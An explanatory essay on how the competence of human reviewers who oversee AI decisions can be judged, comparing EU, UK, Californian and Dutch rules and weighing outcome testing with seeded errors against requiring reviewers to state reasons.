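# What makes a human reviewer competent to oversee AI decisions

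## What a reviewer of AI decisions does and what the law asks

Human oversight of AI decisions means having a person, the reviewer, check what an automated system has decided or recommended, with the power to change it. Organisations use such systems to sort job applications, score credit risks, look for fraud and assess claims for public support. Legislators in several jurisdictions have either made human review a condition of using these systems or exempted organisations from stricter rules if they have it.

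In an invented example, a benefits officer is reviewing a claim for housing support. An AI system has compared the claimant's declared income with their bank records, found a conflict and recommended refusal. The officer can validate the recommendation, which means letting it stand after review, and the claim is then refused. Or she can override it, which means replacing or rejecting it, perhaps because she sees that the payment that took the account over the limit was a loan from the claimant's sister and does not count as income. Settings like this are ordinary. A UK government register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Some of those tools detect welfare fraud, and others score the risk of claims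 for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age.

The claimant's circumstances and the rules of the scheme determine whether the recommendation was correct. The officer can accept or reject it in either case, so a review can end in four ways.

| | Officer validates | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation to refuse is correct** | An ineligible claimant gets nothing | An ineligible claimant gets money |
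| **Recommendation to refuse is wrong** | An eligible claimant gets nothing | An eligible claimant gets support |

A wrong refusal that the officer validates is the hardest error to find afterwards, because it looks like a sound refusal in the office's files unless the claimant appeals. Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that she overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct ones that she overrides. Both are necessary because the percentage of correct outcomes can mislead. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong. An officer who validates them all ends with 950 correct outcomes and a catch rate of zero. A colleague who overrides 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and 60 of the 950 correct ones ends with 930 correct outcomes, but 40 eligible people receive support because of her.

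An officer who validates everything may do so not out of laziness but out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, traces this bias to trust in the system's apparent expertise. That trust is strongest where the system does difficult calculations or handles specialised data that the person feels unqualified to question. The output also frames the options before the person has begun to think about the case. In a 2023 experiment cited in the briefing, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The radiologists were doing the work they had trained for, so a professional qualification evidently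 does not remove the problem. The EDPS adds that some reviewers doubt the output but follow it because they fear the consequences if they override it and it later proves correct. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for both situations, in which a person signs a decision that the system has in effect made.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros under the GDPR in August 2026. Uber's systems had suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority found that Uber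 had neither properly informed the drivers nor provided adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, but that does not establish how competent the reviewer must be.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the reviewer's abilities in more detail than any other rule considered here. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the Act would cover the housing claim. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it (here, the benefits office).

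Article 14(4) concerns the provider, who must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can spot anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
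- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For the benefits officer, this might mean a manual that warns about irregular income, a screen that shows which payments led to the recommendation, and a button for rejecting it. The provider's duty is to make these abilities possible, so it may have complied in full even if the officer never opens the manual or presses the button. The item on automation bias covers only awareness of the tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still follow the machine.

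Under Article 26(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The provision doesn't define "necessary" or set a diploma, examination or pass mark. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did, but they need not include the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it.

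Article 14(5) of the Act requires at least two reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and each must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer may act on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second check helps most when the second person tends to make different mistakes from the first. Two officers who look at the same match score may well both trust it too much, and having them verify the match separately only partly solves this problem. The Act's logging rules for these systems require a record of who verified a match, but not of why they confirmed it.

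These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to flesh them out were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Systems already in use by the starting date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost four years before Article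 26(2) applied to its officers.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged and directed the Commission to write guidelines on applying both. It rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. The original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The new one requires measures "to support the development of" that literacy and adds that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. The legislators explain in the recitals that they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed heavily on smaller firms. The change matters less for reviewers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) will still require them to have the necessary competence, but the Act now sets no minimum for people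 who review the output of other AI systems.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

British law defines when human involvement is too slight to count as review. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provision comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu notes in *Automated decision-making* (2026), a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. The new law generally allows them, with tighter limits where sensitive personal data is involved, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation whose reviewers fall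 short of the test has therefore not necessarily broken the law by automating the decision, but it has if it also left out these safeguards, which is likely when it believes its reviewers make them unnecessary.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what makes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. According to the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision, and be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are insufficient because the decisions nobody checks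 have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) took comments on it between 31 March and 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the new one is ready, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the new text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

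The ICO's inquiry into recruitment shows how the test applies to employers. Most of the employers it dealt with believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who went forward. But the evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggested that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject each candidate.

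The manager in that case study had the training and the authority, and reviewed the green candidates properly. But on the same afternoon, with the same tool, the manager had no meaningful involvement in the decisions about other applicants. General evidence about the manager, such as a training certificate or a job description, would not have revealed this. A benefits officer who studies the recommendations to pay but accepts the recommendations to refuse without review would fail in the same way, and her failures would harm the people with the most to lose.

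The ICO's *Human review*, a section of its audit toolkit for organisations that use AI, is more practical than any of the legal texts. It says organisations should give reviewers appropriate qualifications, adequate training and a manageable caseload, and should log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. A log of overrides alone would miss the wrong refusal that the officer validated, because the officer let the decision stand. A later item partly fixes this by advising organisations to log review decisions in general, together with the considerations behind the final decision. The toolkit also includes an optional "mystery shopping" exercise, which supplies deliberately misleading information when the human disagrees with the AI, to find out whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a test of the reviewer.

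### California and the Netherlands

Real human involvement also determines whether California's privacy regulations apply. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, and they do not apply if a business's reviewer meets a three-part definition. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

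Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that this would let companies do the bare minimum. Citing automation bias, some asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority, and that they consider a thorough description of the system's logic from its developer. The agency declined. In its answers to public comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, it contends that a duty to analyse the output already includes giving the task the time and resources it needs, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". It calls the definition "a clear performance-based standard". "Performance" here seems to mean doing the analysis, since neither the definition nor the reply mentions how often the reviewer has to be right. A Californian benefits contractor could satisfy all three parts of the definition with an officer who analyses every file carefully but misses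 most of the errors.

The Dutch regulator that fined Uber had published guidance on human intervention a year earlier, in July 2025. The guidance is for organisations that want enough human involvement in their decisions to keep them outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes a set of questions and examples about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The regulator says human intervention should contribute to the decision and not be merely symbolic, and warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. That makes whoever arranged the work partly responsible for a bad review. The regulator offers the guidance as practical help and education, so it creates no new duty to prove anything about an individual reviewer.

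### What each text accepts as evidence

The table compares these rules on four things that an organisation might have to show about a reviewer. It covers only the provisions on reviewers, so it leaves out, for example, the separate rules that often require public bodies to give people reasons for a decision.

| Text | Correct results | Recorded reasons | Qualification | Test of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
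| AI Act, Article 14(4) | No | No | No; the system must make five abilities possible | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | No; two people must confirm a match | No | Competence, training and authority, undefined | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | No | No | Competence, training and authority, undefined | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | No | No | Support for AI literacy, with no set level | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No | No | No | No |
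| ICO draft guidance | No | A record of how the human took part | Suitable training and qualifications | No |
| ICO audit toolkit | Error limits for the AI system only | Yes, above all for overrides | Appropriate qualifications, undefined | Optional |
| Californian definition | No | No | Must know how to interpret the output | No |
| Dutch guidance | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

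As the first column shows, no rule in the table sets a catch rate or a false override rate, even though a reviewer who catches no errors protects nobody. This is understandable, because the rules have to cover cases as different as mammograms and job applications, and an office often does not learn which of its refusals were wrong. Legislators and regulators have instead relied mostly on words like "competence", "qualified" and "meaningful", and left each organisation to decide how to meet those standards.

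Suppose a claimant challenges a refusal, and the head of the benefits office has to show that the officer who validated it was competent. The office could produce the officer's record, showing how many wrong recommendations she had caught and how many sound ones she had overturned. It could have her explain the refusal to someone who can check each reason against the file. Or it could document her caseload, the time she had for each claim and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system. An officer might do well on one of these and badly on another, and the law does not yet settle which would prove her competence.

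## The case for judging reviewers by their outcomes

For the claimant in the housing case, a review is worth having only if it stops a wrong refusal. People who favour judging reviewers by their outcomes therefore consider the benefits officer competent if she reliably tells wrong recommendations from sound ones and acts accordingly. They think her diploma, explanations and working conditions matter only insofar as they change her results, so the best evidence of her competence is a record of her decisions checked against the right answers.

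### Reliable people who cannot explain themselves

The outcome view closely resembles process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half and need not be 100%. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork.

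Suppose two officers override the same wrong refusal. One does so because she has learned from hundreds of files what a family loan looks like on a bank statement, and the other because he is in a generous mood. Both are right about this claimant, but only the first used a process that will usually give the right answer for the next one. Goldman's theory doesn't require her to describe that process.

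Laurence BonJour objected with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York. If a reliable process were enough to justify a belief, this one would be justified, but BonJour thought it plainly wasn't. Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of the processes they have found reliable and unreliable, and that Norman's clairvoyance resembles processes most people list as unreliable. An employer can deal with a reviewer like Norman more simply, by testing him. If he identifies 48 of 50 wrong recommendations and leaves the sound ones alone, the employer has evidence that he is reliable, which Norman did not have about himself.

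The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit, and wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". The stock example is the chicken-sexer, a hatchery worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex quickly and accurately, supposedly without being able to explain how. (In practice, instructors can describe some of the anatomical differences.) A hatchery can test a sexer's skill by letting the chicks grow up and counting the mistakes.

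Neonatal intensive care offers a better documented case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain to researchers how they did it, but interviews about particular incidents eventually brought out a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An examiner relying on a textbook could have failed these nurses at first for giving no reasons, and later for giving reasons that contradicted the textbook. The interviews were useful because they led to a training programme for new nurses, but the nurses interviewed were already good at the job before anyone had identified their reasons.

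### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, and Klein had long studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted if the environment contains regular cues to the right answer and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide, because people can't tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels, and flimsy but consistent evidence tends to make them overconfident.

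Kahneman and Klein draw on an earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well (livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts) and others in which they don't, including college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors. Legislators now want a human to check AI in the kinds of decisions this second group makes. In *Expertise*, Collins points to the lack of feedback, since recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out and judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

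The benefits officer meets the first condition fairly well. The scheme has written rules, and a transfer from a sister probably looks much the same from one bank statement to the next. Her feedback is much worse, because she learns that she validated a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, probably months later. The feedback may even mislead her. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is a physician in the early 20th century who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out. An officer who hears of few appeals could likewise conclude that her refusals are sound, even if many of the people she refused had given up.

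In lending, the cues are weak. Few borrowers default, which makes defaulters hard to identify. Kahneman and Klein recommend leaving such judgements to algorithms, which apply weak cues consistently. The reviewer of a credit-scoring system is therefore checking a machine at a task it probably does better than she does. She may still catch errors caused by information the system was never given, such as a misfiled document. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise the algorithms, but warn that supervisors tend to become passive.

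So most reviewers of AI decisions probably lack at least one of the two conditions, usually the feedback. This makes years in the post weak evidence of skill, and an office that wants to know how good its reviewers are has to measure their performance.

Judging reviewers by their outcomes also requires deciding what to measure. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for a professional to be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Reliabilists face a similar difficulty, the generality problem. When a man looks out of the window and believes there is a maple tree outside, the process he used could be described as vision, vision in sunlight, or vision of maples in the afternoon. Each has its own success rate, and it isn't obvious which one determines whether he is justified. Goldman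 responds with the example of a basketball player, Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots. Her friend Henry can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it.

Henry has a point, but he has watched Geraldine take roughly the same shot over and over, so he knows less about how she would do from the other end of the court. Likewise, a good record on claims from salaried employees is little evidence of how well a reviewer would judge claims from the self-employed. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study read the green candidates' files and only glanced at the red ones, but could still have had an excellent record overall. An outcome test therefore needs separate results for each kind of case that matters.

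### Tests instead of checklists

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor might check whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the AI Act. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that someone has made the reviewer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, that the reviewer has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records whether they detect the bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

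The checklist is easy to use, but an officer who validates everything could satisfy every item on it, and only the test could reveal the problem. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement can count as compliant, especially if the organisation may justify its approach afterwards as the best possible.

Testing costs much more than a checklist because designing and interpreting a study takes training in psychology or a related field. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after a system update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor could begin with a checklist and turn to testing where the answers are not clear enough. That would save money, but an organisation with clear paperwork would pass even if its reviewers caught no errors.

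### What a percentage hides

A test needs a score, but the percentage of correct final decisions is inadequate, as the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors showed. Suppose two new reviewers oversee the same system. Reviewer A approves every recommendation, while Reviewer B catches 40 of the errors but also overrides 95 sound recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
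| Wrong recommendations caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% |
| False override rate | 0% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 950 (95%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison of reviewers because it separately measures how well they distinguish cases that need action from those that don't, and how suspicious they must be before they act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

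In the standard version of the theory, each recommendation makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound recommendations follows a bell curve. Her suspicion of wrong ones follows a second bell curve of the same width but centred higher, and the two curves overlap. She overrides any recommendation that raises her suspicion above a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

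B's two rates are enough to work it out. She overrides 10% of the sound recommendations, and a bell curve has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so her threshold lies 1.28 above the centre of the sound cases. She overrides 80% of the wrong ones, which puts the same threshold 0.84 below the centre of the wrong cases. The centres are therefore 1.28 + 0.84 apart:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.12

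Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations. A reviewer who overrides sound and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she overrides 50% or 80% of them. The formula gives no value for A, who never overrides a recommendation, because z(0) is infinite, but A has also shown no ability to tell sound recommendations from wrong ones.

B's 95 wrong overrides still do harm, since each one pays someone who is not entitled. Let M be the harm from a missed error and W the harm from a wrong override. A's decisions do 50M of harm, and B's do 10M + 95W. B does less harm when 40M is greater than 95W, or when M is more than about 2.4 times W. An office should therefore prefer B if it thinks turning away an eligible family is at least two and a half times as bad as paying an ineligible one.

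Statistics cannot determine what that ratio should be. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, a working group on law concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. A benefits office makes that judgement even if it doesn't mean to; ranking its staff by the percentage of correct decisions, for example, sets the ratio at one.

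B could respond to such a ranking by raising her threshold for overriding, without getting any better or worse at telling cases apart. When both kinds of mistake count equally and sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the threshold that gives the most correct decisions is much higher than hers. At that threshold, with a d′ of 2.12, she would catch about 19 of the 50 errors, override about 7 sound recommendations, and score 96.2%. She would then beat A even on the measure that favoured A, but to do so she would have to let the other 31 wrong refusals through.

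A reviewer's override rate is no better as a score. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have overridden exactly the recommendations that were wrong, or they may have followed every wrong one and overridden only correct ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on the use of AI to write and test software, suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. The comparison can expose such a reviewer, but it can't identify a good one.

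### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the officer catches all five wrong recommendations in a test. A reviewer who catches only 55% of errors in the long run would also get five out of five about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test shows only that her true catch rate is above about 55%. For a perfect score on n errors, this lower bound is the nth root of 0.05.

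| Errors caught in the test | Catch rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Above about 55% |
| 10 of 10 | Above about 74% |
| 29 of 29 | Above 90% |
| 45 of 46 | Above 90% |
| 59 of 59 | Above 95% |

As the fourth row shows, an officer who misses one error has to review 46 errors instead of 29 to support the same claim. These numbers also give supporters of the outcome view their first answer to the complaint that a good record may be luck, since ordinary statistical luck becomes a less likely explanation as the record covers more cases. The numbers apply to each type of case separately, so an office that wants to show a 90% catch rate for both salaried and self-employed claimants needs at least 58 errors, 29 for each group.

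An AI with a 5% error rate takes about 580 cases to produce 29 natural errors, and one with a 1% error rate takes about 2,900. Using natural errors to judge a reviewer also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and an office that already knew this would have little need for the reviewer. Offices can avoid both problems with seeded errors, which are recommendations they know to be wrong and place in the reviewer's queue as a test.

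Airport security already tests screeners this way. In Threat Image Projection, as the EDPS describes it, the X-ray machine displays realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for overseeing automated decisions, mainly because it keeps people alert. It also provides the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein found missing from many professions, so seeding errors can train reviewers as well as test them. In a benefits office, someone would have to make sure that no real claimant's payment depended on a planted file.

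The seeds have to resemble the errors the system makes. An invented file with an absurd income figure is easy to catch, but the system's own mistakes may be plausible. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded errors, a measure he devised for AI systems that check one another's code and extends to human reviewers. A reviewer who misses 10% of the seeds and 30% of the system's own errors has a ratio of 3, so her test score overstates her ability to catch the system's errors. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher for people who, like the benefits officer, see the machine's verdict before forming their own view, though he offers this as a hypothesis to test. An office could reduce the problem by making its seeds from recommendations that claimants had overturned on appeal.

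### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. The volunteers missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a paper on mammography. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later experiments have reproduced it many times.

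Rarity matters for mammography because few of the women screened have breast cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the figure at three or four of every 1,000 in North America. Older research on vigilance found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. A mammogram or a benefits file stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, which might make rarity less of a problem.

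In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same problem in a real clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed almost as rare as before. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the session.

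Extra reviewers do not necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student. If each of three people is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when the reviewers are usually right.

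None of these people were reviewing AI recommendations, and the students were beginners. But an officer who reads 95 sound recommendations for every five wrong ones is in a similar position, and the EDPS expects the same loss of vigilance in people who monitor systems that rarely fail. She will probably catch a smaller share of the errors at work than in an examination where half of the files contain errors.

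An office can avoid inflating the officer's results by planting errors as rarely as Evans and colleagues did, but the test then takes a long time. Planting one error in every 100 files barely changes the overall error rate, so the officer must review 2,900 files to meet 29 planted errors. Planting one in every 20 reduces that to 580 files, but she then meets about twice as many errors as the system makes, and that alone may improve her results.

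Supporters of outcome testing can answer that the office should keep adding many cases with known answers to reviewers' work, so that they always work under the easier conditions of the test. Epping and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images was cancerous. The workers also saw images with known answers and got feedback on those. When half of the known images were cancerous, instead of one in five, the workers missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. They also raised more false alarms, which suggests that the feedback mostly lowered their threshold and improved their ability to tell the cells apart less. That could be a good trade for an office that cares most about catching wrong refusals.

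They can also point out that researchers found the effect by counting missed targets. A radiologist's explanation of why a mammogram looked normal would not have revealed that she would have spotted the cancer in a different session.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

Counting errors requires knowing what an error is. The scheme's rules determine whether the sister's transfer counts as income, but they may not determine whether a family's circumstances amount to exceptional hardship, and two careful officers could disagree about that indefinitely. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation as unfair may be right by one definition and wrong by another.

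One reply is to test only the parts of the decision that have right answers. The office plants errors that no informed person would defend, such as a loan counted as income or one child left out of a household of five, and leaves hardship out of the test. An officer who misses such errors is not competent, whatever her views on hardship. For the parts without clear answers, the EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers criteria for what makes a decision good, which lets an examiner mark some of those parts too.

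Another reply is to use expert agreement as the answer key. This is common in medicine, but it carries a risk that Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured for AI systems. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. When she kept only the questions on which the eight agreed, the accuracy of her main set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A panel of officers who trained in the same office could also share a mistake, and a test that drops every disputed file will make whoever takes it look better.

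The AI system's own decisions are the worst standard for judging reviewers. Critics of reliabilism describe Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, and after enough of these notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate. An office that scores its officers by how often they agree with the system makes the same mistake, and it would give A a perfect score.

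Defenders of the outcome view can finally reply that its rivals have the same problem, because a panel that cannot agree whether a refusal was right may not agree whether the officer's reasons for it were good either. That is only partly true, since people who disagree about hardship can still agree that the claimant's accent is irrelevant to it. For discretionary decisions, a test with seeded errors can show that an officer catches the mistakes nobody would defend, but it does not measure her judgement on everything else.

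## The case for requiring reviewers to give reasons

A seeded-error test can't measure how the benefits officer judges exceptional hardship, but an examiner can ask her why she found it in one family's case and not in another's. Stating the reasons for a judgement so that another person can check them against the case is called articulation. There are four arguments for requiring it from reviewers. Reasons expose lucky guesses, they indicate how the reviewer would handle new cases, claimants need them to contest a decision, and a person can hardly answer for a decision without them. Not all of these arguments bear on competence, and some support much less than a duty to explain every decision.

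### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to the town of Larissa and another who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about which way it goes. Socrates grants that a correct opinion is as good a guide as knowledge for as long as the person holds it. But he says people tend to lose such opinions unless they work out why the opinions are true.

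The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls a judgement accurate if it is true, and apt if it is true because of the person's competence. In his example, one gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Similarly, an officer might misread a £4,000 transfer as £400 and override a refusal because of that mistake. If the refusal was wrong for some other reason, the officer's judgement is accurate but not apt. By contrast, BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has a belief about the President that isn't true by accident, but he can't tell it from a belief that is.

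As reliabilists point out, guesses and slips are unlikely to explain a long record of success. But such a record is weaker evidence that the reviewer isn't relying on a cue that happens to work for now. Suppose the AI system misreads statements from one bank because their layout puts the closing balance where other banks put income. An officer habitually overrides refusals when she sees that bank's green logo, without knowing why this works. The logo appears in 90 of every 1,000 files. Then the supplier corrects the misreading, and the remaining errors are spread evenly across all the banks.

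| Per 1,000 recommendations to refuse | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations with the green logo | 45 | About 2 |
| Sound recommendations with the green logo | 45 of 950 | About 88 of 980 |
| Officer's catch rate | 90% | About 9% |
| Officer's false override rate | About 5% | About 9% |

Her record before the update is excellent, and ten times as many cases would only confirm that. After the update, she does no better than someone who overrides 9% of refusals at random.

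A colleague might override the same files because he has noticed that the system mistakes the balance for income. Until the system was corrected, his record would be identical to hers. But when the supplier announced the correction, he would know to stop, because he has tied his opinion to a reason, as Socrates recommends.

Reliabilists can answer that the officer's habit was reliable only while the misreading lasted, so the office should retest her after the update. That would work if the office chose the right test, but it might reasonably make its seeded errors from recommendations that claimants had overturned on appeal. Most of those would date from before the update, nine in ten would carry the green logo, and she would pass again. Asking her why she overrode the recommendation in one of these files could quickly reveal the habit.

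Her stated reasons might not reveal that she is reacting to the logo, because she may not realise it herself and may sincerely say that the figures looked wrong. Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes invent the reasons they state. Sosa's account doesn't help much here either, because an archer's shot can be apt even if the archer can't describe the technique. Sosa reserves a higher grade, reflective knowledge, for people who also understand why their belief is apt. The argument from luck therefore gives an examiner good grounds to ask for reasons, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer who can't give any lacks skill.

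### Cases outside the record

A competent reviewer can also handle cases unlike any she has met, but her record contains no such cases. Her reasons can indicate how she would decide them, because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports (Schauer, 2009, *Thinking Like a Lawyer*). Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days when rain is forecast. The officer's bare decision to override covers only one transfer from one sister. Her reason, that the claimant has to pay the money back, also covers a loan from a friend, and it implies that she would count a gift from the same sister as income.

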